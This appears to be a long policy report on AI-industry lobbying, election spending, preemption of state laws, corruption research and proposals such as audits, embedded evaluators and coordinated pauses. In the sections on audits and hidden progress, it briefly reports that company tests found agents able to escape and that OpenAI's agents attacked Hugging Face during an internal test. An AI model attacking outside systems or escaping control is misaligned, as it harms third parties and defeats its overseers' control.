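| News media | Shaping what journalists report | 7 |
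| Donations and gifts | Paying for campaigns, or offering speaking invitations | 4 |

The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed any law. The researchers interviewed a small sample, recruited partly through their own contacts, and excluded anyone then working with a company that builds general-purpose AI. The interviews took place before the large AI election funds existed, so donations would probably rank higher today.

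Supplying expertise is the hardest form of influence to judge. Companies sometimes help pay for technical staff in government. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that such staff make offices less likely to propose the most extreme rules. This might be regulatory capture, or the experts might be weeding out bad ideas.

Companies could exploit their expertise by swamping regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal consultations about AI and found little sign of it. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But a citation count doesn't measure influence, and a company can save its most persuasive information for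 a private meeting.

### China as a lobbying argument

According to Wei and colleagues, companies regularly told policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an "arms race" with China. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a more critical 2026 study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists the national interest among the most common justifications for policies that favour the industry. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws relies on the same reasoning.

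The argument that regulation would slow the United States in the AI race is useful to lobbyists because they can make it against almost any rule. Every rule places some burden on companies, and a legislator can't easily prove that the burden won't matter in a race. Whether the argument is right depends largely on how far ahead the United States is.

Companies can also cite competition with China when they ask for government help. In the Washington Examiner's *Big AI subsidizes the Left* (2026), Joe Grogan, a former Trump adviser, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of presenting competition from cheap Chinese models as a national emergency. Voters seem harder to persuade than officials. After the November elections, Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "beat China" had not resonated where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

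### What the companies spend on lobbying

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record.

Those last three figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, published a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to accounting methods. Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the lobbying law. By the watchdog's count, the three companies' combined spending rose 61 percent in a year.

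The sums are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic spent about 12 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue that quarter. Some of the requests may also serve the public. According to UA.News, OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection when competitors share information. Developers might need such protection to coordinate on safety.

Lobbying totals are also a poor measure of personal access. Lau, Frame and colleagues recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the administration allowed H200 sales to China. After Huang resigned in November 2026, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's board to take him back, and it reinstated him 11 days after he left.

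### Two election networks

The 2026 congressional elections were a test of a more expensive way to influence AI rules, spending through super PACs. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two networks of super PACs campaigned over AI, each with one arm supporting Democrats and one supporting Republicans.

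| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Winners among candidates backed | 41 of 48, with two races then uncalled | 10 of 17 |

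The spending and results come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the same amount.

Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, a linked non-profit, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic bars the group from spending the company's money on elections. But a restricted gift can still help a campaign by paying for other work, which frees other donors' money for elections.

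Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke federal disclosure rules. The news site The Intercept reported this, and the network did not respond to the site's request for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### The Alex Bores primary

The most expensive fight was over one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to keep him out of Congress. The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026).

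News reports gave different totals for AI money in the race because they counted different groups at different times.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| About $18 million | Leading the Future and groups partly funded by Anthropic, six days before the vote |
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First, from later filings |
| About $23 million | The same two networks, in Bloomberg's report after the November elections |
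| Over $27 million | Every AI-linked super PAC on either side |

The highest total, from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, includes spending by two groups outside the main networks. You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million for Bores. DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and safety supporters, spent $2.5 million. Bloomberg's total is higher than the total in the filings because it puts Public First's spending at $15 million instead of about $13 million. Bloomberg doesn't explain the difference, but it got Public First's overall spending from the group itself, so its figure may include costs that the filings don't list under this race.

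Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about four points on 23 June. AI money probably did not decide the race, since the groups supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind Lasher, which made the outside spending on the two sides roughly equal. The retiring congressman and the governor also supported Lasher.

The attacks may have helped Bores by making him nationally known. Bettors on Kalshi put his chance of winning at 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race and at 31 percent the day before the vote. Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies".

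The campaign was meant to warn other politicians, as a crypto super PAC had done in 2024 by spending over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. If the warning worked, it would deter politicians from introducing bills, which election results would not show. But the campaign also cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman dropped after a backlash from OpenAI's employees.

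### Did money elect the winners?

Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but this is poor evidence that its money won seats. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The two super PAC networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

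A network that backs likely winners will have a good record even if its advertisements change no votes. Suppose, using invented odds, that 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 95 percent chance of winning without help and the other eight each had a 40 percent chance. On average, about 41 would win (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4).

Public First's record does not prove that its money changed results, either. If all 17 of its candidates had been in even contests and its money had had no effect, the chance of at least ten winning would still have been about 31 percent. Its winners include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, but both ran as Democrats in a year when their party took both chambers.

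Money is more likely to matter in a primary, where few people vote and the candidates often agree on most issues. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly won her primary with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First group, but nobody knows how she would have done without it.

A candidate's defeat is also weak evidence of whether the money worked. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost a seat her party had expected to hold. The advertisements might still have narrowed her defeat. Comparing similar candidates with and without AI money, or polls in places that did and didn't see the advertisements, would test the money's effect better than counting winners.

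A donor who supports a candidate in a safe seat can still hope to gain access to the future legislator, and a few friendly legislators can be enough to weaken or delay a bill. But candidates may not side with the donors who supported them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

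### The attempt to override state laws

The industry's lobbyists have most wanted Washington to set a single national standard that overrides state AI laws, but it had not done so by December 2026.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senate votes on a 10-year ban on state AI laws | Removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump orders a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws, and threatens some broadband funds | In force, but an order cannot repeal a state law |
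| March 2026 | White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not enacted |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would bar new state rules for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Not enacted |
| November 2026 | The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposes letting stricter state laws survive | Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed by 1 December |

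Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes most of these steps. CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

The industry fared better in Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026 while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. The privacy group EPIC says the new law drops important safety and testing requirements (*EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Governor Jared Polis had already voiced reservations when he signed the original law.

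Trade associations argue that different rules in 50 states would be confusing and costly, especially for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects that even a three-year federal override of state rules is too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026) reports both positions in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

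Even with the new Democratic majorities, blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one. A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, where Democrats will have about 56, and Trump can veto it. This makes it hard for Congress to override state laws or to impose strict federal rules on companies.

### Laws that companies supported

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, points out that OpenAI opposed the bill 15 months after Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was essential. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that Anthropic had endorsed. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

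New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also became milder before it was final. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, in line with California's approach, according to Janssen's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (2026). Anthropic earned $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the act, although OpenAI's president later helped pay for the campaign against the act's author.

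In both states, the industry got a weaker law rather than no law. That is consistent with successful lobbying, but also with legislators learning from criticism. After his veto, Newsom asked independent experts for advice, and they recommended greater transparency.

### Too little regulation, or rules that burden rivals?

The AI industry might block rules the public needs, or its leading companies might welcome rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Grogan accuses Anthropic of the second, saying that tougher state laws would burden new companies more than rich ones.

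Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were worried about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that this applied to frontier AI at the time. Most interviewees also did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that companies could capture a central regulator, but concedes that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

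The cost of training is another reason to doubt the second worry. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, reaching the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would add less than 4 percent to the cost of one such run, so a start-up unable to pay for compliance would also be unable to pay for training a model the act covers.

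A licence would be a much greater barrier, because a regulator could refuse newcomers altogether. Altman proposed licensing for powerful models in 2023, so the second worry has some basis. But the state laws that passed with company support require no licence and place their main duties on the largest developers.

A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would spare them new costs while competitors have to catch up. The laws in California and New York fit this fairly well, since several leading developers had already published safety plans. Such a law would make rivals somewhat more careful, but it would not require the leaders to slow down.

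## Does corruption speed AI development up or slow it down?

Lobbying can change the rules for a whole industry, while a bribe usually gets one company past them. Economists have two opposing theories about how corruption affects innovation.

According to the "greasing the wheels" theory, corruption helps firms get past slow officials. For example, if a bribe cuts the wait for a pointless permit from a year to a month, the firm can start work eleven months sooner. According to the "grabbing hand" theory, officials send money, contracts and licences to firms with connections instead of more capable ones.

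Bribing officials to get around a rule benefits the public only if the rule serves no purpose. A bribe saves time when it gets a data centre past a useless form, but it endangers other people if it gets a model past a failed safety test. Officials who can take bribes for faster approvals also have a reason to create delays. Daniel Kaufmann and Shang-Jin Wei found in 1999 that firms that paid more bribes spent more time dealing with bureaucrats.

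In AI, corruption could also speed up a favoured developer while slowing the rest of the field, because chips and electricity are scarce. Suppose a leader has 80,000 chips and its only rival has 20,000, and research speed varies with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model. A corrupt official can redirect chips either way:

| What the official does | Leader's research | Rival's research |
|---|---|---|
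| Moves 15,000 chips from the rival to the leader | 9% faster | 50% slower |
| Moves 30,000 chips from the leader to the rival | 21% slower | 58% faster |

Favouring the leader brings the most capable models sooner but leaves the rival far behind. Favouring the rival slows the leader, though the closer contest may tempt both to cut back on safety.

### Italian firms that employ politicians

Italian local politicians often have a second job, and they control many of the permits that firms need. *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2018) matched firms' accounts, staff and patents from 1993 to 2014 with the national register of local politicians. A firm counted as connected if it employed at least one local politician. On average, 4.5 percent of firms in an industry were connected, but these firms provided about a third of all jobs.

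Politically connected firms added staff 3 to 4 percentage points a year faster than similar firms, but their output per worker grew 1 to 3 percentage points more slowly. Those employing a high-ranking politician were about 24 percent less likely to close in any year. The largest firm in a market typically employed the most politicians per 100 office workers and applied for the fewest patents. Large firms also tend to innovate less in the United States, so size may explain part of this pattern.

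Firms might hire politicians because they are already growing, so Akcigit and colleagues tested whether the connections cause growth. They compared firms employing politicians from parties that had narrowly won a local election to firms employing politicians from parties that had narrowly lost. Chance largely decides elections this close. In the following year, employment grew about 4 percentage points more in firms connected to the winning parties, but productivity growth showed no clear difference. The productivity estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the test could have missed a sizeable gain or loss.

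In markets where the share of connected firms was 10 percentage points higher, the entry rate of new firms was also 0.3 points lower and employment growth was 1 point lower. These are correlations, but they may arise because connections ease the burden of regulation for the firms that have them, while newcomers without connections still face the full burden. In the final version of *Connecting to Power*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023) conclude that the overall gains from connections do not offset the losses.

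The study is better evidence about political connections than about corruption, because employing a politician is not bribery and many of these politicians may have done nothing improper.

### Chinese research subsidies before and after the purge

In 2020, Chinese officials below the national level controlled 580 billion yuan of research subsidies, about 64 percent of the government total, so companies had good reason to befriend them. *Corruption, Government Subsidies, and Innovation* (Fang, Lerner and colleagues, 2019) studied what happened when such officials suddenly left.

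The version published in 2023 covers 42 top provincial officials removed for corruption between 2012 and 2018 and 52 unexpected changes of leadership at provincial technology bureaus, according to Stanford SCCEI's *How Anticorruption Enforcement Shapes R&D Subsidies and Firm Innovation in China*. The researchers measured a company's merit by its patents relative to its research spending, and used its entertainment and travel spending as a share of revenue as a sign of corruption. The corruption measure is rough because that spending includes honest business trips.

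In the 2019 draft, merit and entertainment had about the same influence on subsidies over the whole period. A company one standard deviation above average on either measure (ahead of roughly five in six companies, if the measure followed a bell curve) received about 10 percent more in subsidies. But entertainment mattered mainly before officials left, and merit mainly after.

The link between a company's subsidies and its later patents was also at least twice as strong after the departures as before. In the published version, a one-standard-deviation increase in subsidies after the departures was associated with a 56 percent increase in later US patenting.

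If entertaining officials had only helped good projects get their money faster, removing those officials should not have strengthened this link. The results therefore favour the grabbing hand theory. However, Fang and colleagues stress that they have not shown that subsidies cause innovation. Officials may have begun choosing companies that would have innovated without the money, in which case the 56 percent overstates the country's gain in inventions.

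In provinces where nobody lost their post, fear of punishment alone made officials less likely to reward companies that entertained them, but no more likely to reward merit.

### Police contracts and facial recognition

A government can also speed up a technology by buying it for political reasons. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI. It combined data on almost 3 million government contracts, news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest, and the companies' registrations of new software.

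Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. The results were similar when unrest was predicted from the weather, which helps address the concern that fast-growing cities might have both more protests and more AI companies. The purchases seem to have strengthened political control, because weather that usually encourages protests led to less unrest where police had already bought more of the technology.

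The suppliers innovated more, too. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. These included products for commercial customers. Winning such a contract also tripled a company's chance of starting to export. Companies without contracts showed no sign of harm, and some may have benefited.

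Police contracts bring income and access to government data that a company can reuse in other products. One contract required a system covering at least 30 million people. Beraja and colleagues tested whether better relations with officials explained the growth by comparing police contracts with those from other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, in places with similar unrest. The police contracts led to more new commercial software, so political ties alone probably do not explain the effect.

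Corruption here means using public office for private gain, as when an official takes a bribe. Police who buy software to suppress protests are using public office to keep a regime in power. A local leader may win promotion by preventing unrest, but that reward comes from superiors, not from the supplier. Such a purchase can greatly harm the people under surveillance without being corrupt in this sense. A police chief who took money to choose a weaker supplier would be corrupt, but the study does not measure how often this happened. Some of its contract records list losing bids, which researchers could use to look for winners that were weaker than the companies they beat.

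The findings do not transfer easily to frontier AI. Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as mostly small inventions and do not claim that repression is the main source of China's progress in AI. Police data are especially useful for recognising faces. Training a frontier language model takes far more computing power than a city police contract would normally pay for.

### Who gained and who lost in the known cases

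Individual cases can show what happened to money or chips, but few of them reveal what an abler company would have done instead.

| Case | Who gained | Who was displaced or lost out | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's chip fund and Tsinghua Unigroup | Unigroup's chairman, his relatives and associates | The state and other shareholders; no displaced chipmaker identified | Probably some waste, size unknown |
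| Chinese military procurement | Officials and the people who paid them | Probably honest bidders, though none is named | Possible harm to weapons, unknown for AI |
| Chip smuggling | Smugglers and Chinese buyers | Lawful buyers, when chips are scarce | Higher in China |
| Indonesia's temporary data centre | Officials and the winning bidder | Taxpayers and probably other bidders | No known effect on frontier AI |

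### China's chip fund

In 2022, Chinese authorities began investigating the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which is the state's main investor in chipmaking. The South China Morning Post reported that the investigation covered at least three of the fund's senior executives, including its former president, Ding Wenwu. Caixin Global's *China sentences former chip magnate to death with reprieve for corruption* (2025) reports that the crackdown also included Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup.

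In May 2025, a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence. *Former Tsinghua Unigroup chairman Zhao Weiguo receives suspended death sentence* (Qin, 2025) lists his crimes as embezzlement, illegally benefiting relatives and associates, and harming a listed company. According to Li's *China Hands Suspended Death Sentence to Chipmaker Unigroup's Former Boss*, they cost the state about 1.4 billion yuan ($194 million).

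Zhao's conviction shows that an insider enriched himself and people close to him, but it doesn't show that a better chipmaker lost its funding. Unigroup borrowed heavily to expand and defaulted on its debts in 2020, but Yangtze Memory, which it had helped found, still became China's leading maker of flash memory.

State support for chips continued after the investigations. In May 2024, the government launched a third Big Fund of 344 billion yuan, almost as large as the first two combined. Zhao's 1.4 billion yuan is about 0.4 percent of that amount. Fortune (2024) described the earlier efforts as producing notable failures and corruption scandals but also some prominent successes.

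Bad investments made for corrupt reasons could have cost much more than the theft. But corruption at the fund probably limits Chinese AI chips less than the lack of ASML's best lithography machines, which honest managers could not have bought either.

An older scandal damaged capability more directly. The Hanxin, promoted as China's first home-grown computer chip, was exposed as a fake in 2006.

### Chinese military procurement

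A recent Chinese conviction shows that bribery in defence contracting can last for decades. Tan Ruisong, a former chairman of the state aircraft maker AVIC, took more than 613 million yuan in bribes between 1998 and 2024 to help people with company acquisitions and project contracts. He also embezzled almost 90 million yuan and traded on inside information. A court gave him a suspended death sentence in March 2026, according to ECNS's *Ex-AVIC chairman handed suspended death sentence* (2026).

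In August, another court sentenced Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy director of the defence industry regulator, to ten years in prison. He had also run the regulator's centre for reviewing military projects. The Standard's *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026) reports that he took more than 55 million yuan in bribes between 2008 and 2025 in return for help with approvals and investments. He took more than 11.7 million of that after he retired, by selling the influence of his former posts, according to Anadolu's *China's former defense official sentenced to 10 years in jail for bribery* (2026).

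Neither report mentions AI or names a company that lost a contract. Zhang may have sped up some approvals, but nobody outside the case can tell whether those projects should have been approved.

The claims about weapons are stronger. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that US intelligence had linked corruption to Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel and to faulty silo lids. Outsiders cannot verify this. The Pentagon said later that year that investigations into the corruption might have disrupted China's military modernisation.

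Anti-corruption campaigns can slow procurement for a while even if they improve it later, because new officials need time to learn their jobs and may be afraid to sign contracts. Anadolu says investigations or purges have affected about 52 percent of senior military posts in recent years, though it gives no source for the figure. This turmoil could delay military uses of AI, but it matters less to companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which do not depend on defence contracts to train their models.

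### Chip smuggling

Smuggling gets chips past export controls, much as a bribe can get a company past a regulation, but it need not involve a corrupt official. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The smugglers used false paperwork and put a fake company's labels on the chips. Prosecutors did not describe any payments to officials.

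Bribery could still help smugglers elsewhere. A customs officer might ignore a false label, or a licensing official might approve a buyer that exists only on paper. Because successful bribery leaves few traces, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it is rare.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate of 140,000 is about 68 times the number DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But the chips went to many buyers, and small, scattered batches are hard to combine for a large training run.

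Chip smuggling almost certainly makes Chinese developers faster than they would be if export controls were perfectly enforced. Its effect on the whole field is less clear, because smuggling does not add to the supply of chips. When Nvidia cannot meet demand, each smuggled chip is one that a lawful buyer has to wait for. If that buyer would have made better use of it, smuggling slightly slows the field as a whole.

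### Indonesia's temporary national data centre

Indonesian officials rigged a tender for Lintasarta in return for kickbacks, costing the state an estimated $9 million. *AI's Political Impact* uses the case to warn that such corruption could become routine if checks on officials failed, but it does not identify the losing bidders or compare their technology with Lintasarta's.

Prosecutors argued that the project's poor security contributed to a ransomware attack in June 2024 that disrupted more than 200 public bodies. But the attackers hit a centre in Surabaya run by Telkom, the state-controlled telecoms company, rather than by Lintasarta, so the rigged tender may have contributed little to the attack. A fair tender would also not have changed who could train a frontier model, because the project stored government data and ran public services.

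### How much of this applies to frontier AI?

In most industries, an official who favours a friend passes over many firms that might have done better. But few companies can use the resources that frontier training requires. If every applicant for a block of chips is already a frontier developer, a corrupt choice among them may affect which one leads more than how fast the field advances.

Corruption can slow research much more if the favoured company cannot train a frontier model. Suppose an official gives such a company 10 percent of a country's AI chips. If the company leaves them idle, research by the other developers slows by about 5 percent (1 − √0.9). If it rents half of them to a capable developer, the slowdown is about 2.5 percent. If it rents out all of them, research might barely slow, and corruption would mainly change who gets rich, since the connected company would still collect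 the rent.

The Italian finding that market leaders innovate least may not apply to AI either. The biggest spenders on AI research make many of the best models, and close competition has forced them to keep improving. An official who favoured a leading developer could therefore speed up frontier AI development, although favouring a large Italian firm would not speed up innovation.

The grabbing hand theory is more convincing over longer periods. If officials had reserved every advanced chip for well-connected companies, a newcomer such as DeepSeek might never have trained a competitive model. Nobody can count the companies that corruption prevented from starting, so its harm to the field is easy to underestimate.

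Corruption that gets around official delays would help most when a capable developer is waiting for electricity or a permit. Leniency about safety tests would also speed up a developer, but it would put everyone else at risk.

On balance, corruption probably slows innovation across most industries, but none of these studies measures its effect on frontier AI. Patents and registered software are poor measures of a model's capability, and the field has too few developers for a comparison like the Italian one. The public cases also do not show that corruption has changed any frontier model's release date.

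## Which measures would change these incentives?

Different incentives need different measures, and each measure needs someone to enforce it. Companies would still race each other if corrupt officials were removed, and officials could still sell favours under a law that slowed every company.

### Audits or a limit on research

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

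1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

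The companies also agreed to meet to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, though its text suggests that governments might later turn the four layers into law. It has no deadlines or penalties, and AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had all four layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor.

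Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race. Each developer could still choose how much compute to spend on making its models more capable, so it would gain as much as before from getting ahead. Audits could lower the risk if they led developers to do more safety research, but developers would respond by racing faster, because delaying a month removes less danger when models are safer.

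| Compute spent on safety | Research share when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

The last row probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up. It leaves no compute for customers, which is possible only because the developers in Gan's model ignore income from them. A company with Anthropic's bills could not ignore that income. Gan also assumes the higher safety shares rather than estimating whether audits would produce them. Audits could slow development in a way the model leaves out. If an auditor found that a company's agents could escape, the company might pause to fix its systems, as OpenAI did in September after its own tests.

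A common rule on research would reduce the danger far more in Gan's model, but it would be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to see what a company's chips were doing, and the company could disguise research as work for customers. The rule also would not bind Chinese developers, and even the mild version Gan considers, a delay of at most 12 months, could exceed their average lag of seven months. No American law limits how much compute a developer may use for research.

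The AI Futures Project, which supplied several of Gan's inputs, has described a compromise in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government limits how high that risk can be. A company above the limit would have to change its plans, so the assessments would affect how fast it develops AI. The group thinks this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent, but these figures are judgments about a scenario.

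### Letting rivals see hidden progress

Developers can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by adding a fixed lag before a developer's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. They find that a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain, because a developer that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

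Suppose two developers have agreed to work at half speed, and one secretly switches to full speed. The cheat will be ahead by half a month of full-speed work if its rival notices after one month, and by three months if the rival notices after six. If profits grow by 0.5 a year at full speed, as in the earlier example, the cheat's profits would be about 2 percent higher in the first case and 13 percent higher in the second.

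The extension treats hidden models as harmless until release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Early disclosure may therefore matter even more than Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests. But it can also do harm, because developers in Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race take more risks when they know how strong their rivals are. Ideally, rivals would quickly learn whether a developer was keeping to an agreed pace without learning how it had built its models.

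Embedded evaluators could provide this information. Amodei wants organisations such as METR to have ongoing, employee-like access to a company's systems, training and safety practices, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders with such access can measure a speed-up that the public cannot see. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, and a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. An evaluator that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no payment.

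An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Industrial plants there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The experiment instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and subjected their work to spot checks. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to claim falsely that a plant met the standard, and that the plants polluted less. AI evaluations are harder to check than factory emissions, but the conflict of interest is similar.

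Anthropic has proposed something like this for AI. Its plan for regulation would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would use a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping", The Decoder reports. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have only promised to accept embedded evaluators. Evaluators may also find it hard to keep companies' secrets. The Federal Trade Commission plans to demand testimony from METR, an evaluator, in its investigation of AI companies, according to AI Central.

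### Can competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

Developers that trust each other's evaluators might still break the law by agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust (competition) law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms (the "rule of reason"), but they treat some agreements as automatically illegal ("per se"), including ordinary agreements between competitors to limit output.

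*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding for their work would endanger the public. Companies that lose antitrust cases can owe private plaintiffs three times their damages.

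The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four versions in *Coordinated Pausing*, all triggered when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The last column gives Felstead's assessment.

| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
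| Collective | Developers that have promised each other to pause | High |
| Shared auditor | One auditor, under separate contracts with each developer | Lower, but still real |
| Legal duty | The law | Very low |

Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement. A law requiring the pause would avoid this problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy, but Congress has not passed such a law.

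Some lawyers are more optimistic about a joint slowdown. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and so helps competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. But the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean up emissions beyond what the law required, according to the same article. Unlike the carmakers, AI developers would hold back capability to improve safety, but a court might still object to competitors agreeing on how good their products should be.

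The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, sees no need for one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspects that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption want to keep out newcomers.

The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that competitors could usually share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that similar guidance could cover flaws in AI models, but probably would not settle whether companies may coordinate their pace of development. The Justice Department was considering new guidance in September. New guidance would not prevent private lawsuits, and one already accuses leading developers of coordinating a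 slowdown, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

### Officials' investments

A blind trust can keep officials from knowing which listed shares they own, but it can't hide a family business from them. Trump would still know that he owned part of World Liberty, so only a sale would remove that conflict of interest. Federal law has provided for approved blind trusts since 1978, but does not require a president to use one.

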